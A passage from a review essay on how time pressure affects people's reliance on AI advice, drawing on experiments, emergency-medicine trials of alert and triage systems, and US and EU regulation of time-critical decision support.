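On the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the program only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The program was wrong on about seven of these, so even if every disagreement was justified, people accepted at least three-fifths of its genuine errors. They probably missed these errors because they mostly involved students whose facts suggested the wrong answer, whereas the planted errors contradicted the facts on the screen. Extra checking time helps when people can see or already know something that contradicts the adviser.

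### How a timer changes reliance on advice

Overreliance means following an adviser's recommendation when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, a correct but second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers used a slightly broader definition of overreliance, counting every case in which a participant gave the same answer as the AI and it was not the best one.

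In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for twenty minutes, either without a timer or with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. They could keep working on a puzzle after the countdown ended. Each cell of the table gives the result without the timer, then the result with it.

| Advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
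| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer raised overreliance by 18 percentage points but lowered the average score by only 0.03. Most of the advice was good, and half of the bad recommendations still earned half a point. Advice also helped more under time pressure, adding 0.23 points per puzzle with the timer and 0.11 without it. Relying on the adviser was therefore a reasonable way to save time in this game, but it would be less reasonable where one wrong answer does far more harm than several right answers do good.

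In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 56% with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under the timer kept working quickly after it was gone, which may have hidden the timer's effect. If the same happens at work, staff who train only on fast drills may hurry through cases that allow more time.

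The best recent evidence on professionals comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate on the screen. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown. Without the program, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3. With the program, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Participants were therefore more accurate on average when they had both the program and the countdown than when they had neither.

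Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful reliance using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with the program's wrong estimate. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, the program led a participant from the wrong side to the right one. The advice improved the average estimate, but when participants changed sides to agree with it, they were wrong slightly more often than right.

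The 7% could understate or overstate the effect of wrong advice. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the program was right, so the rate among wrong recommendations must be higher. But people's estimates vary from day to day, and no group repeated the task without the program, so the advice may not have caused some of the 38 changes.

In these harmful cases, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but with only 19 widely scattered cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

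### Whether the person or the adviser answers first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees or thinks of. People adjust away from that answer, but this takes effort and they often stop too soon. The anchor is the adviser's answer if the advice is on the screen from the start, or the person's own answer if they give one before seeing the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues estimated the program's influence by treating each final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's earlier estimate and the program's. The program's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose a pathologist's estimate alone would be 20% and the program's estimate is 31%. A weight of 0.41 gives a final estimate of 24.5%, while a weight of 0.48 gives 25.3%, which is over the threshold for the DNA test. A second measure of reliance also rose under the countdown, from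 0.48 to 0.54, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is sensible to move halfway towards the estimate of an equally good and independent adviser, so a weight near 0.5 isn't a mistake in itself. But the pathologists also moved towards poor estimates from the program, although less strongly. More experienced pathologists relied on the program less.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice reduces overreliance, but it can take time. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under the timer overrelied on 44% of bad recommendations when they answered first and 59% when they saw the advice at once. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the average scores were almost the same. At those speeds, a person would finish about 22 puzzles in twenty minutes instead of 29. A triage nurse with a full waiting room might reasonably prefer to see the advice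 at once, while an officer with a single alarm to judge might prefer to answer first.

Whether people should answer before or after seeing the AI's advice may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they overrelied on the AI. On hard puzzles under the timer, answering first raised accuracy from 55% to 70% in the half who overrelied more. The other half were about as accurate either way, and were faster when they saw the advice at once. The researchers chose this comparison after the experiment, so the result needs to be replicated. They could predict which half a participant would fall into from the participant's behaviour in the first ten minutes, but not reliably from a personality questionnaire.

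Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had for a first look and how long they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more often when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of a longer first look depended on the task.

This seems to contradict Rastogi and colleagues, whose participants followed wrong advice less when they had more time. The order of the advice probably explains the difference, because in both experiments people with little time tended to stay with whichever answer came first. Rastogi's participants saw the program's answer at the start, while Cao's had already given their own answer, which they generally kept.

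Answering first therefore also has a drawback, because a hurried person may keep a wrong first impression when the adviser is right. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of veterinary radiologists using AI to read X-rays, compared answering first with seeing the advice first. According to Swaroop and colleagues, it found no difference in the time taken. They also cite it for the concern that experts may pay less attention to advice once they have reached their own answer.

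Having people answer before they see the AI's advice could cause much less delay if the AI is slow anyway. In the alien puzzles, the AI's recommendation was ready at once, so any time people spent forming their own view added to the total time. If a model needs fifteen seconds to reason, a nurse could use those seconds to look at the patient and make a provisional judgement. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

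### When the help arrives with minutes left

Some decisions, especially in cyber incidents, must be made within minutes and require a person to combine information from several documents. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 online participants seven documents about a polluted water supply and asked them to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for errors and repetition.

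| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start, but people given 30 minutes did better if they began without it. The evidence that the effect of access depends on the time available is strong, but some of the differences between individual groups are uncertain. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were both clearly better than late access, but neither was clearly better than no access. With 30 minutes, no two groups had clearly different essay scores.

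In the short window, participants who got the chatbot late had the lowest average score. It was lower even than that of people who never had the chatbot, though this difference could be due to chance. The late group had the chatbot for the last three minutes and twenty seconds, and 38% of them described being unable to use it effectively. They may have lost writing time to reading its replies. This suggests that an adviser that reasons at length can answer before the deadline and still be too late to help.

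With 30 minutes, people who used the chatbot only at the end wrote about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided, a benefit the essay score doesn't show. Eight participants who had argued only against the settlement added an average of about two arguments in its favour. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main points of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those who worked alone. An analyst who has to defend a decision later, or revise it when new evidence arrives, may need to remember more.

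### Early drafts that the adviser later changes

An adviser can show a quick draft and keep reasoning, as in the earlier worked example. None of these experiments tested an adviser that changed its advice after people had seen it. The results on anchoring suggest that a draft would influence the final decision even after a correction, especially if the correction came with only a few seconds left.

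In the worked example's 40-second window, showing a draft raised the share of right decisions from 89% to 91%, provided that people always accepted the later correction. The result changes if people ignore half of the corrections. If the later answer corrects six of the 18 wrong drafts in every hundred and never spoils a right one, ignoring half of the corrections leaves three errors, and people's own checking catches a quarter of those. The share of right decisions then falls to 88.75%, slightly below the 89% without a draft. Showing a draft lowers the share of right decisions if people ignore more than about 44% of the corrections.

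The effect would also depend on what the person does with the draft. A nurse who uses it to decide which symptoms to check first loses little if it changes, but one who has already sent a patient to the waiting room has to reverse that decision. An organisation could reduce the risk by making changed answers look different from confirmed ones, but it would need to test whether people notice.

### What people infer from a delay

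People may also judge an answer by how long it took. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with a total of 1,928 participants. In one, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts on a seven-point scale. They rated a human colleague's slow forecasts at 4.85 and fast ones at 3.34. They rated an algorithm's slow forecasts slightly lower than its fast ones, at 4.69 and 4.91.

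Participants thought that slow forecasters, whether human or algorithm, had put in more effort. But 81% considered forecasting difficult for a human, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm, and they took effort as a good sign only in a human. The effect of an algorithm's speed grew as participants gained experience. In a study with twelve football predictions, the difference between slow and fast predictions rose from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 on the last.

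Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, reached a more favourable conclusion about delay. Park's later thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes experiments in which people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's advice. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and about how they and the algorithm had reached their estimates.

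The two research groups measured different things. Efendić's participants mostly read phrases such as "after a long pause" and did not have to wait. They had little other information, so the delay could only affect their opinion of the forecaster. Park's participants could work on the task while they waited. They benefited from the extra time to think, which they could also have had if the algorithm had answered at once and they had waited before deciding. In an emergency, deliberately slowing the adviser would leave less time to act.

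People may read delay differently when a task seems hard. In two of Efendić's studies, each with 100 participants, the researchers told participants that some predictions were difficult because the forecaster had very little information. Participants then rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, a Neuroscience News report on a more recent study of AI response times, also raises the concern that people may trust slower systems more even when their output is no better.

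Taking a long pause as a sign of care would often be a mistake when the adviser chooses how long to reason. The tests of interrupted reasoning suggested that a model still reasoning at the deadline is probably working on a hard case, so an officer who makes this mistake could trust the adviser most when it is least reliable. A stated probability would be a better guide, if the adviser is well calibrated and the officer has time to use it.

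### How people interpret stated confidence

People can misjudge the accuracy of a model's answers even when the model is well calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. When people have little time to decide, a long explanation uses up some of that time and can discourage them from checking the answer.

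A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people under time limits can use a simple statement of the program's confidence. It had 479 participants and used the same student task. This time, the program lacked three of the facts that people could see, so they had a real chance of correcting it. One group got 25 seconds when the program's confidence was below 75%, and 10 seconds otherwise. Another group got the same times and also saw the confidence labelled "low" or "high". Other groups got 17.5 seconds for every case, 10 or 25 seconds at random, or 25 seconds with no advice.

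The table shows how often people were right on the cases where the program was wrong and had low confidence.

| Group | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random time | 36.2% |
| Same time for every case | 36.4% |
| More time when confidence was low | 37.5% |
| More time when confidence was low, with the label | 43.8% |
| No advice | 61.8% |

Extra time without an explanation hardly helped. With the label, people caught more errors, but they still did 18 percentage points worse than people who had never seen the wrong advice. The program was right on only about half of its low-confidence cases, no better than guessing between pass and fail. When an adviser's recommendation is no better than a guess, it might help more to point out the relevant facts and recommend nothing.

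The label helped on one kind of case but did not clearly improve overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group that had advice. People who got extra time without the label also began to disagree more with the program's high-confidence predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that participants came to distrust the program because they spent longest on its weakest cases and did not know why. No group saw the label without the change in time, so the experiment cannot show what effect the label would have alone.

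None of the groups saw the program's percentage. A number gives more information than "low" or "high", and readers have to guess what a word such as "likely" means. But a person with five seconds left may not have time to work out whether 72% is enough to justify an action. An organisation could set a threshold for each action in advance, and the adviser could show both the number and which side of the threshold it falls on. This would give the person a quick rule to follow and still let them see the difference between 72% and 99%.

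People's confidence is a poor guide to how carefully they are checking advice. With the program's help, the pathologists' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, and they relied on the program more when they felt more confident. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that, in the same task, their confidence was almost the same with the countdown (3.63) as without it (3.65), although they relied on the program more with the countdown. People in a hurry may therefore not notice that they are checking less.

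An adviser could avoid some of these problems by answering only when it is confident, but people may then trust it too much. Swaroop and colleagues gave another group advice on only some puzzles, in a random order. Without the timer, this group overrelied on advice shown with the puzzle more than people who got it every time did. With the timer, the researchers found no such difference, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

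### How many seconds a check needs

Rastogi's first experiment allows a rough comparison between giving extra time to the person and giving it to the adviser. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 12 cases out of 100. If people catch its errors at the same rates as they caught the planted ones, 6.2 wrong decisions remain when they have 10 seconds to check and 4.0 when they have 25. If the adviser used the extra 15 seconds to reason instead, it would have to reduce its errors from 12 to about 7.6 to achieve the same result, a cut of more than a third.

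That is a demanding target. In the tests of interrupted reasoning, Qwen3-14B made 27% fewer errors on multiple-choice questions when its limit rose from 512 tokens to 2,048. Generating the extra tokens would take about 31 seconds at 50 tokens per second. On these figures, it would be better to give people that time to check the advice. But the calculation assumes that people can recognise the adviser's errors and never overrule it when it is right. In Rastogi's experiment, giving people extra time made no visible difference when the adviser made genuine errors, so the adviser might as well have used that time to reason. An organisation therefore needs to know what share of its adviser's errors its own staff can recognise from the evidence they have.

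The experiments don't support a single minimum number of seconds. People who had practised with the same ten facts caught about half the planted errors when they had ten seconds to choose between pass and fail. People solving the alien puzzles under a timer spent 41 seconds on each one and still followed 59% of the bad recommendations. A better guide may be the time a trained person needs to make the judgement without help. Rastogi and colleagues chose 10 to 25 seconds because a trial run suggested that this range went from barely enough to comfortable. People solving the alien puzzles without AI advice or a timer took 86 seconds, about twice as long as those who had both. Someone given much less time than the unaided judgement takes can probably catch an obvious slip but cannot reconsider the case.

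Any such figure needs testing on the people and decisions it will apply to. Most participants were online workers who could lose at most a small bonus, and the pathologists judged research images with no patient waiting. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, while their experiment used a fixed countdown. Bad advice was also unusually common. About 42% of the predictions in Rastogi's first experiment were wrong, and 40% of the recommendations in the alien puzzles were wrong or second-best. People who see an error every few cases have a reason to keep checking, and no participant had to stay alert through hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one appeared.

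## Trials and deployments in emergency medicine and triage

Emergency services have tried fast AI advice on real patients. In one randomised trial, stroke treatment began sooner with an automated alert. In another, the alert came before emergency call dispatchers recognised the problem themselves, but it had no clear effect on what they did.

### How triage works

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, set out its four steps:

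1. A patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment, such as help with breathing, gets level 1.
2. A patient who is confused, in severe pain or likely to get worse quickly gets level 2.
3. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids. A patient who needs none gets level 5, and one who needs a single kind gets level 4.
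4. A patient who needs two or more gets level 3, or level 2 if a vital sign is dangerous, such as a heart rate above 100 in an adult.

Under-triage means giving a patient too low an urgency level, which can delay treatment. Over-triage means giving too high a level, which takes staff and beds from other patients. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% of patients got the wrong level but only 3.3% were under-triaged, so about nine in ten errors were over-triage. An adviser with the same overall accuracy could be more dangerous if most of its errors were under-triage.

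The time available after triage depends on the illness. In a cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood, survival falls by 7–10% for each minute before an electric shock if nobody gives CPR, according to long-standing American Heart Association guidelines. For a stroke caused by a blocked artery in the brain, doctors may be able to pull the clot out through a catheter (thrombectomy). The target is to begin within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival, according to Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*.

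Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines give doctors more time to gather evidence when the diagnosis is uncertain and the danger is less immediate. They recommend antibiotics within one hour if the patient is in shock or very probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they recommend that doctors investigate first, for up to three hours.

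### An earlier alert that dispatchers did not follow

When someone phones about a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has to recognise it and tell the caller how to give CPR. Dispatchers miss up to a quarter of arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the program randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The researchers compared the calls that turned out to be real arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

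| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program detected the arrest (average) | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest (average) | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest at all | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| CPR instructions began (average) | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

The differences between the groups could all be due to chance. The program detected cardiac arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not make them noticeably faster. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

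One likely reason is that most alerts were false. The program processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for cardiac arrests that had happened before an ambulance crew arrived. It detected 85% of these, or about 940, and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the other calls, or about 4,370. Only 17.8% of its alerts were therefore correct, although it was right about more than 97% of calls. A dispatcher who saw an alert had good reason to keep questioning the caller before acting on it.

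The program also gave dispatchers no reason for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Dispatchers, who were already listening to the caller, learned only that the program suspected an arrest. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have trained dispatchers more to improve compliance.

Following every alert might still have been the better policy. Across both groups, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, but the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7% and about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A city might accept this if it has ambulances to spare, but otherwise the extra trips might delay help for other patients.

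The trial was designed to detect a ten-point improvement in the recognition of cardiac arrests, so it could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. Dispatchers may also have learned from the visible alerts to recognise arrests better without them, which would have hidden part of the benefit.

The program missed about a quarter of all calls during the trial because its servers were too small and sometimes went down. Trained dispatchers handled those calls as usual, so the failures did little harm. They would matter more in a service that had cut staff or training because it relied on the program.

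### Stroke alerts that saved time

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at four Houston-area hospitals. The software checked brain scans for a blocked artery and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, on average less than five minutes after the scan. The team could also view the images and message each other in the same app. The hospitals switched the software on one at a time, mostly in random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from gradual improvements in care.

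Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for differences between patients, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The software ran fast enough to preserve most of this benefit, but a more accurate version that took five minutes longer might have lost almost half of it.

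The alert probably helped more here than in Copenhagen because it prompted other people to start work. A Copenhagen dispatcher was already on the phone asking questions when the alert appeared. Several teams have to prepare to treat a stroke, and an early alert lets them do so at the same time instead of one after another. The messaging may have helped as much as the detection. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also suggest that staff worked faster because colleagues could see how long they were taking.

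The share of patients who could live independently after 90 days rose from 32% to 42%, but the difference could be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, much more than an 11-minute improvement would normally explain, and the researchers had no clear explanation. They note that fewer patients had a blocked carotid artery or serious bleeding in the brain after the change, though these differences could also be due to chance.

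More recent evidence comes mainly from comparisons of care before and after hospitals installed the software. Akhter and colleagues, one of whom worked for the company that makes it, found faster treatment in a study of 222 patients. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, describes another study, of 262 patients, in which treatment began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. Hospitals are always trying to shorten these times, so some of the improvement in such studies might have happened without the software.

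### Two sepsis alerts

Hospitals have had very different results with sepsis alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a program made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold studied, the program would have flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the program and had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert could have helped most.

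Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, TREWS. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

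Response times were not randomized. Clinicians may have responded sooner to patients with clearer symptoms, who could have done better for other reasons. The result supports acting promptly on a good alert, but it does not show that installing the alert saved that many lives. It also isn't a direct comparison with Epic's program, because the two studies measured different things.

### More evidence and more thought

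Emergency records can help separate the value of extra evidence from the value of extra reasoning, because they show what staff knew at each stage. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and two experienced physicians for up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages in 79 cases from a Boston hospital. The table shows how often their lists included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

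| | Triage | After the emergency physician's assessment | Admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 79.7% |
| First physician | 54.4% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Second physician | 48.1% | 50.6% | 68.4% |

The evidence gathered between triage and admission improved o1's accuracy by 13.9 percentage points and each physician's by more than 20, so waiting for tests added a lot, even for a strong model. When o1 and the physicians had the same evidence, o1's advantage was largest at triage. Its list at triage was more accurate than either physician's after the emergency assessment, but less accurate than either physician's at admission.

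The version published in *Science* has 76 cases and similar results, according to epocrates, which reports that o1 scored 67.1% at triage and the physicians scored between 50.0% and 55.3%. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that his main conclusion was that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

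The study did not vary how long o1 reasoned. o1 did better overall than GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length, but the two models also differ in other ways. All the patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, and the triage information already included a nurse's notes, presumptive diagnosis and urgency level. A correct list of diagnoses also doesn't settle how urgent a case is, where the patient should go or what to do first, which Brodeur and colleagues point out are the main decisions for emergency staff.

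Srirag and colleagues tested how well models judge urgency from conversations between a nurse and a patient. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned an urgency level after the first four turns and again at four later points. The researchers scored agreement with the recorded level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. They did much worse with the conversations, and improved little or not at all as they saw more of each one.

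In a further test on 50 conversations, each model could commit to a level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models committed early, and the best scored 0.295. Three emergency clinicians waited longer, and all scored above 0.88. Scores this high are surprising given how often nurses assign the wrong level in practice, and they may partly reflect how the researchers simulated the conversations. But the models also did poorly on conversations that two clinicians had written.

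The models could identify warning signs in the later turns but did not use them well. In four open models, the probability of the correct triage level fell on average by a factor of two to six from the first check to the last. Deleting the opening complaint changed the results, but deleting later parts of the conversation had little effect. For these models, waiting for the patient to say more would have taken time without improving the advice.

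The later answers still contained useful information. Zhu and colleagues gave the facts from similar conversations to a simple statistical classifier, which does no reasoning, and its accuracy rose as patients answered more questions. After ten questions, it matched the recorded level in 59% of cases, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

Zhu and colleagues also had eleven language models question simulated patients. The models had gathered about 19% of the available facts after two questions and about 53% after six. The next four added only 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. A nurse in a hurry could therefore stop at six and lose fairly little, unless the missing facts include one that would change how urgently the patient needs care.

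### Urgency advice to the public

People use ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, without a clinician present to correct its mistakes. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department.

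Those 64 responses came from only four cases, covering two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors were about one patient with worsening asthma. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies. It did badly when the danger came from how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, it listed a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning, but then wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

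Adding test results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing over-triage. Under-triage of the emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, but that increase could be due to chance.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same 60 cases. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to reply to the same messages with one letter. Every free-text "error" recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as less urgent than the emergency department. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had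 to check or report.

Conditional advice can be safe for someone who can check the condition immediately. A nurse can measure oxygen in seconds, but a patient at home may not own an oximeter. A one-letter answer is faster to read but omits the conditions. In a separate test on a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the emergency letter in only 4 of 25. An organisation that shortens an adviser's answers to save reading time therefore has to test whether the shorter answers give different advice.

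In another test, chatbots' stated confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. The chatbots in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) rated their confidence in each answer, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that a chatbot under-triaged. A person with a minute to spare could not have used the ratings to decide which answers to check.

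Results also differ between products, so an alarming figure for one is a poor guide to the others. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that a tool designed for physicians tended to err towards caution.

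### Fast mode and longer reasoning on triage

The largest comparison, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), used the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. It scored AI triage on agreement with the urgency levels that physicians had assigned at the time. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models: GPT-5.3 Instant, which has no reasoning setting, and GPT-5.4 at very high effort.

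| Test | Fast model | Reasoning model | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital records, agreement with physicians | 0.176 | 0.258 | Nedos and colleagues |
| Written cases, original prompt | 81.7% | 80.8% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 86.7% | 85.8% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Patient's wording, free-text answer | 74.2% | 81.7% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |

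In the Greek records, GPT-5's thinking mode agreed with the physicians more often than its instant mode, but both did worse than DeepSeek v3.1 (0.467) and Gemini 2.5 (0.465). The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of mode. The instant mode failed to predict more than three-quarters of hospital admissions. On the written cases, the reasoning model did better only when it answered in free text, and part of that advantage could come from differences between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

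Srirag and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they tested the same models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning slightly improved one small model's performance but worsened that of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two larger open models. Those models were already misusing the later evidence, and more reasoning did not correct that.

None of these three studies imposed a deadline, so they measured accuracy but not delivered value. The Copenhagen and Houston trials timed the care of real patients, but they used specialised detection programs, not language models that can reason for longer or shorter periods. The evidence lacks a trial that varies an adviser's reasoning time and records both when its advice arrives and what the nurse then does.

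For now, a hospital has little reason to make a nurse wait while an AI adviser reasons longer about a patient's urgency level. The measured gains are small and inconsistent, and the nurse could spend the time examining the patient. Longer reasoning is easier to justify once the patient has a bed and needs a diagnosis, because waiting a minute for an answer may then delay nothing.

### How regulators treat time

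US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

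The FDA's 2022 guidance treated time-critical use as a failure to meet the third condition, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives. The 2026 guidance considers it under the fourth condition, on independent review. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the overall approach stays the same. The reasoning is now easier to follow, though. According to a summary by CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA's view is that software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

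Failing the test does not ban a product, but it allows the agency to regulate it as a medical device. The stroke software in the Houston trial already had the agency's clearance. Covington notes that the guidance still does not define "time-critical". A triage adviser that answers in two seconds and leaves the nurse a minute to check seems safer than one that answers in fifty seconds and leaves her ten seconds, yet both serve the same urgent purpose. A developer cannot tell from the guidance how much those extra seconds would affect its legal position.

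The European Union's AI Act lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, along with those that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help. The Copenhagen program would probably fall into the second group if a service installed it today. The duties for these listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

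The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and decide not to follow it. These tasks take time, but the Act doesn't set a minimum.

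## The record of missile warning

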